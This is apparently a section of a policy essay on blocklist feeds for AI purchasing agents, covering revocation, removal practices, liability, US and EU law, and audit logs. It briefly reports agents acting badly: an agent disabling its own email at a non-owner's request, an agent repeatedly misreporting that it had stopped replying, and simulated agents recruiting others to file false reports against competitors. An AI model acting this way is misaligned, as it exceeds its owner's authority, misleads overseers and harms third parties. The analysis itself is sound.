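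This works well between businesses that already deal with each other. But a purchasing agent has no subscription when it first finds the supplier, so it would have to query the issuer or download a list. A query has the same privacy problem as OCSP, since it reveals to the issuer which company is about to buy from whom. A downloaded list avoids this if it covers enough suppliers.

The notice should also state exactly what it withdraws. If the supplier cancels its agent's permission to sell, helper agents that relied on that permission should normally lose it too, but they should keep it if the supplier merely changes the company that vouches for its agents. GlobalSign's software failed to distinguish between two cases much like these.

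When no answer arrives, agents can put off acting, which browsers mostly can't do. A person won't wait an hour for a web page, but a purchasing agent can hold the order, do other work and try again. Failing closed is therefore less disruptive for an agent than for a browser. An operator could have the agent fail open when it reads a price list and fail closed before it hands over passwords or money, with an alert to a person if the outage lasts. Agents should retry at random intervals, because thousands retrying at once could overload the service as it recovers.

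### Revoking or letting permissions lapse

The alternative is to issue permissions that last an hour or a day and renew them only if nothing is wrong. Suppose a thief copies the credential of the supplier's agent at a random moment but cannot renew it. The supplier notices the theft after two hours, and a revocation takes another hour to reach everyone.

| Lifetime of the permission | Average time for misuse if it simply lapses | Average time with revocation |
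|---|---|---|
| 47 days | 23.5 days | 3 hours |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 3 hours |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Revocation makes a large difference to the longer permissions but none to the shortest, which always expires before the notice arrives. The figures in the last column hold only if every recipient checks for revocations, whereas expiry protects even those that don't.

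A thief who controls the agent itself can also renew its permission. Expiry then stops the misuse only after someone notices the theft and the issuer refuses to renew. With one-hour permissions, misuse would last about 2.5 hours on average, slightly less than with revocation. With 24-hour permissions, it would last about 14 hours.

Very short permissions make every agent depend on the issuer's uptime. In July 2017, Let's Encrypt's system for issuing certificates was down for 2 hours and 41 minutes. Suppose an issuer of agents' permissions had the same outage, and agents normally renewed halfway through each permission's life. Every agent with a one-hour permission would have had to stop work, while no agent with a 24-hour permission would have been interrupted. Short permissions fail closed by design, so an operator who chooses them is choosing to have agents stop work when an outage outlasts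 their permissions.

Neither method is quick enough to stop a theft as fast as the one in the Argentine case, which took 17 minutes. A thief who stole a one-hour permission would still have that long to use it in about 72% of cases. The permission should therefore also be narrow, for example allowing the creation of new accounts but not the export of existing ones.

A company could combine the methods by giving its agent a long-lasting, revocable identity and short-lived permissions for particular tasks. If someone reported the agent for suspicious behavior, the issuer could decline to renew the riskiest permission while it investigated, and leave the rest in place. If the report proved false, the issuer could grant a new permission within minutes, and no stored copy of a revocation would keep customers away for days. The issuer might still abuse this power. In the discussion of Rowley's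 second report, DigiCert opposed letting CAs revoke without a reason, because some had tried to use revocation to hold on to customers.

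## Correcting a wrongful block and answering for it

An issuer that wrongly revokes a credential can often replace it within minutes, because it already knows the holder. But the sign-in supplier may never have heard of a feed that lists its agent, and it can't make the publisher answer. Mail senders have had this problem since the 1990s. Lewis and Sergeant's guidelines (RFC 6471) describe how a well-run blocklist treats the people it lists. The guidelines represent the consensus of a research group on spam, but they aren't binding.

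### What a publisher should offer the parties it lists

A publisher should explain on its website what gets an address listed or removed, and it must follow those criteria. The guidelines let the publisher choose the criteria. Some publishers kept "spite listings" of people who had insulted them, and Lewis and Sergeant see nothing inherently wrong with this if the publisher discloses it. Disclosure protects mail operators, who can choose a different list, but it does much less for the person listed out of spite, who has no say in which lists other people use.

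Publishers must also disclose when their listings include anything they have no evidence against, such as the rest of an address range in which a few addresses sent spam. If a feed lists all of a supplier's agents because one was accused, readers should be able to see that.

Each listing should have an audit trail, preferably a public one. The publisher can hold back details that would help an attacker, such as the location of a spamtrap. The sign-in supplier would need to know when the alleged theft happened, which version of its agent was involved, which criterion the agent broke and what kind of evidence the publisher has. With these details, rather than just the label "malicious", it could search its own logs for the exchange without the publisher having to name the customer who complained.

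People who want an entry removed should have a private way to ask, and the publisher must not use its own list to block their requests. A publisher could easily make this mistake with agents, because a support agent that reads the feed may refuse to deal with the supplier's agent. More than one person should be able to remove entries, in case the main administrator is on holiday.

The publisher should reply within two days and must reply within seven, unless it has already told the person that further discussion won't help. If it replies and removes the entry within two days, readers that poll every 48 hours, as MoltThreats users do, would all have the correction four days after the complaint. If it takes the full seven days, the correction could take nine days to reach them all. That is a long time for a supplier that has lost most of its customers, and the nine days are counted only from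 when it complains.

Lewis and Sergeant also recommend "no questions asked" removal for many lists, especially those that detect repeat offences quickly. If a feed that relies on customers' reports did the same, a thief could ask for removal and keep stealing for months. The publisher could still respond to a removal request by changing the block to a requirement for human approval while it reviews the evidence. An innocent supplier would soon get some business back, and a person would still have to agree before an agent handed over any passwords.

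Publishers must never charge for removal or for faster handling. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) said that perhaps the most controversial part of the guidelines was the advice to avoid lists that charge. Lewis and Sergeant worry that such fees look like extortion. A publisher that earned money from removals would also have a reason to list more people. Having the supplier pay for an independent check avoids this problem if the publisher neither receives the money nor chooses the checker.

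### How a listed agent could clear its name

The supplier first has to find out about the entry. Lewis and Sergeant knew of more than 700 public DNS-based lists in 2012, far too many for a small company to check by hand. A refusal might not name the list. Some publishers require mail operators who don't follow the usage instructions to leave the list's name out of their refusals. This spares the publisher some complaints, but the sender can't tell from the refusal which list caused it.

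The publisher could write to the supplier when it lists the agent. A real thief would learn little from this, because they would notice the refusals anyway. But the publisher needs a contact address, and most of the agents that Xiong and colleagues found on blockchain registries had no valid file describing a service, let alone a contact.

The evidence the supplier needs depends on the accusation. If the theft never happened, the best answer is a complete record of the exchange. If it happened because of a fault that the supplier has since repaired, someone has to test the repair. The operators of some lists of insecure mail servers did this by scanning the server again. Lewis and Sergeant limit such automatic scans to one a day.

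Agents are harder to retest because a fault may appear only occasionally. If the old version copied passwords in one exchange out of 50, an unrepaired agent would have a 13% chance of passing 100 test exchanges. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 149 clean exchanges, and even then the result is useful only if the agent treats testers and customers alike. Removal criteria should also be reasonably related to the reason for the listing, as Lewis and Sergeant recommend, so a publisher that listed the agent for copying passwords shouldn't demand a certificate covering the supplier's whole business.

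Agents may judge such appeals poorly. In *Agents of Chaos*, the researcher who claimed that an impostor had taken over the accounts of Doug and Mira's owner offered photographs and answers to personal questions as proof. Both agents rejected all of it, and Doug argued that accepting these methods would let the claimant define what counts as proof. The reasoning is sound, but *Agents of Chaos* notes that it leaves an owner who really has lost their accounts with no way to regain the agents' trust. The supplier would be in the same position if it had to convince every purchasing agent separately. A publisher can prevent this by stating in advance what evidence it accepts and having a person assess it.

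The correction then has to reach everyone who still holds the old entry. A withdrawn entry should stay in the feed, marked as withdrawn, for as long as old copies may be in use. If it disappears, software that adds new entries to its own list may never delete its copy.

A feed cannot correct every copy of an entry. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* kept long-term notes in files they could edit and reread. A purchasing agent that wrote "never use this supplier" in such a file could keep refusing the supplier for months after the publisher had apologised. Noting the entry's identifier and checking its status each time would be safer.

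### Who could have prevented the block

Even a quick correction doesn't bring back lost sales. Besides the supplier itself, five parties had some chance to prevent the loss.

| Party | What it controls | What it could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Whether to accuse, and in what words | Its own logs, and whether an ordinary error would explain them |
| Publisher | What enters the feed and how soon it leaves | The full record, the supplier's answer and the reporter's past accuracy |
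| Operator of the consuming agent | Which feeds the agent uses and how it may respond | The feed's policies, and how many of the operator's own suppliers it would block |
| Developer of the consuming agent | The default feed, the default response and the log | Whether the software matches names correctly, and what a wrong entry would do |
| Platform, such as a marketplace or skill directory | Who may sell there, and which feeds it distributes | Records from both sides of a transaction, if it keeps them |

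The **reporter** started the process and may be the only accuser who saw the exchange. But if customers can be sued over honest mistakes, many won't report real thieves, who will go on to rob others. It makes sense to hold reporters responsible for accusations they knew were false or didn't bother to check, but not for careful reports that turn out to be wrong.

The publisher can protect every reader by checking an accusation once. If 10,000 operators each spent 15 minutes checking it, that would take 2,500 hours, and most would learn nothing because the supplier couldn't answer that many inquiries. In the publisher's defence, it didn't itself refuse anyone, and a volunteer who could be ruined by one bad entry would probably stop publishing. The publisher should at least answer for breaking its own criteria, and for leaving an entry in place after receiving good evidence that it was wrong.

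The **operator** could be held responsible because it gave the agent the power to refuse, benefits from the protection and can lift the block immediately. But it can rarely tell whether an accusation is true, and companies are generally free to choose their suppliers. A supplier would usually have no claim against a human buyer who avoided it because of a rumour, and it is hard to see why an agent's refusal should be different. The argument for responsibility is much stronger if the agent breaks a contract, deletes a current supplier's accounts or repeats the accusation to others.

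**Developers** can fix a fault once for everyone, such as the one in the ClawSec script that would wrongly match "helper" with "helper-plus". But they can't foresee every use, and many give their software away. They should answer for their software's defaults and matching errors, but not for settings that an operator has changed.

A platform may be the only party that can contact both sides, and it could pause a listing while it asks each of them for records. But if it became responsible for every mistake as soon as it started checking, it would have a good reason not to check at all. A duty to pass on complaints and act on clear evidence would be easier to defend than a duty to decide every dispute correctly.

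Responsibility is harder to divide when nobody expected what an agent did. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash disabled its own email at the request of someone who wasn't its owner. The paper leaves open whether the fault lies with the person who asked, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access or the company that trained the model. Blaming the agent doesn't help a supplier that wants compensation, since the agent has no money of its own.

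### When the feed came with the agent

Lewis and Sergeant argue that a mail operator who chooses to rely on a blocklist bears the final responsibility for the consequences, because a listing is the publisher's opinion and blocks nothing unless someone uses the list. They say the operator should first consider 11 questions, including how long the list has existed, whether similar organisations use it and whether its removal pages work.

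This is reasonable for someone who types a list's name into a mail server's settings. It is less reasonable when a company buys a purchasing agent with a feed already switched on. The company didn't choose the feed, asked none of the 11 questions and may not know that the feed exists. The developer could have asked those questions on behalf of every customer, so it should share responsibility if it picked a feed with no removal process. The company remains responsible for the powers it gave the agent, and it can no longer use ignorance as an excuse once it learns that the agent is refusing an innocent supplier.

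An agent might also find and install a feed by itself while setting up its tools. No person chose the feed, but the company let the agent install software without approval. If the company were excused because no person chose the feed, companies could reduce their responsibility by supervising their agents less.

Whether a listing is only an opinion also depends on what the entry contains. A DNSBL returns a code, and the mail operator decides what to do with it. PromptIntel describes its recommendation field as an instruction that other agents will execute. A publisher that expects agents to obey, possibly without any person reading the entry, plays a much larger part in the refusal. Lewis and Sergeant's rule still works when an operator has chosen the feed and its entries only describe a danger. When the feed is a default and its entries are instructions, the rule leaves out the publisher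 and whoever set the default, who both contributed to the decision.

### Three American lawsuits

Spamhaus, which is based in Britain, listed the email company e360 as a spammer, and e360 sued in Illinois for defamation and interference with its business. Spamhaus withdrew its defence, so the court ruled for e360 by default, without deciding whether the listing was correct, and awarded $11,715,000 based on a statement by e360's owner. In the first appeal, a higher court upheld the default ruling but threw out the award and the lower court's order against Spamhaus (FindLaw, *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*, 2007).

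After a trial on damages, e360 was awarded $27,002. In *e360 Insight, Inc. v. The Spamhaus Project* (2011), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reduced the award to three dollars because $27,000 of it was one month's revenue from three customers, and e360 hadn't shown how much of that was profit. The company's estimates of its losses had ranged from $11.7 million to $135 million.

The case shows how hard it can be to prove the losses a listing caused, though it didn't settle when a listing is unlawful. The judges saw little reason to think that Spamhaus's staff knew how much of e360's mail the list had stopped. Spamhaus blocked no mail itself, and it gave the list away without recording who used it. The publisher of an open agent feed would know just as little about the sign-in supplier's lost sales, so the best evidence would be in the purchasing companies' records.

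The other two cases depend on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. A year earlier, a New York court had held that Prodigy, an online service that screened its users' posts, was responsible for what it failed to remove. Congress responded by protecting both services that restrict material they consider objectionable and companies that give others the tools to do so.

Zango offered free videos and games to people who agreed to see advertisements. Kaspersky's security software classed Zango's programs as adware and blocked them. Zango sued, alleging that users couldn't override the block. In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 protects makers of filtering software from such lawsuits. It reasoned that people choose to install this software and can replace it if they are unhappy.

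Zango had given up the argument that its programs weren't objectionable, so the court didn't decide whether there are limits on what a company may call objectionable. The law professor Eric Goldman concluded in *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)* that blacklisted companies couldn't use the courts to change a label, though most reputable vendors had their own way to correct mistakes.

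Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried about blocking that users never notice. Those users wouldn't know to switch products or to complain to the blocked company, and Zango had learned of the problem through such complaints. An agent that silently picks another supplier creates the same situation.

The third case was between two competing security companies. Malwarebytes had not flagged Enigma's programs for eight years. In October 2016 it changed its criteria, and its software immediately began to flag Enigma's two most popular programs as potentially unwanted. Enigma claimed that Malwarebytes wanted to take its customers. In the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), two of the three judges held that Section 230 doesn't protect a company that blocks a competitor's software for anticompetitive reasons. The third dissented, saying that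 the law contains no such exception.

The Ninth Circuit divided again in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2023). The majority held that "malicious" and "threat" can be factual claims when a security company applies them to a competitor's software, so a court can test whether they are true. It found "potentially unwanted" too vague to test. The dissenting judge considered all three terms opinions and warned that security companies could now face lawsuits whenever a court disagreed with a classification.

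The case then returned to the trial court, which had already dismissed it twice. Each time, the appeals court had revived all or most of it. MLex's *Malwarebytes fails to get US false-advertising suit by rival Enigma dismissed* (2024) reports that Malwarebytes's third attempt to have it dismissed failed. According to Tushnet's *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* (2024), Malwarebytes had argued that a reasonable customer wouldn't take the labels to mean malware because it published its definitions and criteria. Goldman objects in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that the trial court's reasoning could make every threat warning in a free trial count as advertising.

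These rulings only allowed Enigma's claims to proceed and didn't decide whether they were true. One allegation is that Malwarebytes gave no formal explanation when an Enigma affiliate asked it to reconsider a label (*Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc*, Northern District of California).

The 2023 ruling may give publishers a reason to be vague. If an entry states that an agent sent a password to an outside address, a court or the supplier can test that claim. Calling the agent "potentially unwanted" is safer for the publisher, but it gives a purchasing agent little to act on and the supplier little to answer. A publisher could be both useful and careful by describing what the reporter recorded and saying which parts it has confirmed.

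None of the three cases settles what happens when one agent blocks another:

- The e360 judgment rested on a default.
- Zango involved software that people had installed on their own computers and could remove. It is also unclear that declining to buy from a supplier counts as restricting access to "material", the term in Section 230.
- Enigma sued a competitor over its own labels, whereas a shared feed may combine accusations from many reporters and have no commercial interest in the supplier's market.

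A publisher might also rely on another part of Section 230, under which a service is not treated as the speaker of information someone else provided. A publisher that reprints a customer's report could use that defence more easily than one whose model rewrites reports as instructions to block.

### Protection for sharing warnings

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law behind AIS, gives American companies some protection when they share threat data. It briefly expired during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). A temporary extension keeps it in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

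Business groups want Congress to add a ten-year renewal of the cyber information-sharing law to the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The obstacle is in the Senate, where Senator Rand Paul insists on a provision about speech in any long-term renewal, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

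The Act bars lawsuits over sharing or receiving threat indicators, whether between companies or with the government, if the companies follow its rules, such as removing personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. If the Act expires, it still covers earlier sharing.

This protection would help a reporter or publisher more than the operator of a purchasing agent. The Act allows companies to defend their own systems, but its bar on lawsuits covers monitoring, sharing and receiving, and doesn't mention refusing a supplier. It creates no duty to act on a warning, so an operator can't argue that the law forced its agent to block. A low reputation score for slow service probably isn't a threat indicator, and a court could well decide that an invented theft isn't one either. Axios reported that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, and SAFE couldn't rely on the Act for every kind of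 incident report.

### Where European law could apply

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The sign-in supplier still couldn't use the directive to recover its lost sales, because only people can claim, not companies, and lost income alone doesn't qualify. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, with exclusions for property and data used professionally. A family might have a claim against the manufacturer of their household agent if the agent read a false entry about a photo-storage program and deleted the program, destroying the family's pictures with it. Software that deletes irreplaceable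 files because of one unchecked entry is arguably defective.

The publisher's liability is less certain. The directive's preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product, which suggests that a false entry alone wouldn't qualify. But a feed that an agent needs to work could count as a related service, which the directive treats as a component. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, so the volunteers behind a free skill usually wouldn't be liable under the directive. A company that built the skill into a commercial agent still could be.

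Data-protection law also protects people, not companies, so it wouldn't help a sign-in company. It might help a freelance designer who sells through an agent under the designer's own name. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A listing that cut the designer off from most customers could have a significant enough effect, though one lost order probably wouldn't.

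The designer might even have a claim against the publisher. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay loans. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A feed that agents obey without human review looks similar, although no court has applied the ruling to one.

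Article 22 exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human review and contest the decision. Human involvement has to be meaningful, so an operator can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve every block without reviewing it.

The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Whoever controls the data must then tell each recipient about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A publisher with registered subscribers could do this easily, but one that lets anyone download its feed anonymously, as Spamhaus did with its list, doesn't know whom to tell. This is a good reason for feeds to offer a free subscription to correction notices, even if reading the feed requires no account.

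### When competitors control the list

Suppose the three largest sign-in suppliers jointly run a feed and list a smaller rival on it. An agreement among the three to shut out the rival could break competition law in both the United States and the European Union. Buyers' agents that each decide to follow the feed are not, by that fact alone, agreeing to exclude anyone.

The difficult cases involve rules that look neutral. The three might agree to list any supplier without a certain security certificate, which costs $50,000 a year. They could argue that the certificate prevents thefts, and they might be right. But if it does little for security and only large companies can afford it, the rule is a disguised way of excluding small rivals. The 2015 Act wouldn't settle the matter, because it allows companies to exchange threat indicators without violating antitrust law but states that it doesn't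 permit boycotts.

Competitors should be allowed to take part, since they often understand each other's products best and may be the first to notice a real theft. They could submit evidence and leave the decision to someone with no stake in the market. A publisher could also test each new rule on its members' own agents before adopting it, and publish the results. If the rule would list agents from two of the three founders, the founders would have to change their agents or the rule.

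A biased list also does more harm when more buyers use it. It is a nuisance if it has 50 readers, but it could put a supplier out of business if a large marketplace turns it on by default.

Companies' agents might also coordinate without being told to. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, a few bad agents tried to recruit others to file reports against competitors. It is unclear whether a court would find an agreement between two real suppliers if their agents did this. The agents' messages would be the main evidence, so an operator that deleted them couldn't prove its innocence or find out what its agent had done.

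### The records of a block

An operator that receives a complaint needs to work out what information its agent had when it imposed the block, which may differ from what the feed contains now.

| Record | What it should include | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Feed version | The publisher, the download time and a hash of the copy | Whether the agent used an outdated or altered copy |
| Entry | The full text, identifier, confidence value and expiry date | What the accusation was before any later edits |
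| Rule | The version of the policy, the threshold and the estimated losses | Whether the publisher's instruction or the operator's own policy caused the refusal |
| Action | What the agent refused, deleted or reported, when, and the value of the deal | How much the supplier lost, and what the operator has to undo |
| Approver | The person who approved the block, or the standing policy and whoever signed it | Whether anyone considered this case |

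The last row needs particular care. "Approved by policy" is an honest answer if someone wrote and signed the policy, but "approved by user" is misleading if the user agreed months earlier to accept all future entries, as MoltThreats allows. The log should record which of these happened and what the person could see when deciding.

Ordinary code should write the log, because agents' accounts of their own actions can be wrong. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was "done responding" but kept replying. A purchasing agent might similarly report that it had asked for more evidence when it had only considered doing so. The model's stated reasons are worth keeping, but in a separate record from the software's actions.

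Without records, an operator can't show that it followed a sensible policy or find the other suppliers that the same entry blocked. Operators may still hesitate to keep records that a supplier could use against them in court. An operator can limit the risk to its customers by leaving passwords out of the log and restricting who may read it. It should also set a deletion date that leaves a supplier enough time to discover the block and complain.

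To appeal, the supplier usually needs only the name of the feed, the entry's identifier and the time of the refusal, which the agent can send automatically when it refuses. Operators can test the rest of the log by choosing an old block at random and asking an employee who had no part in it to explain the block from the log alone.
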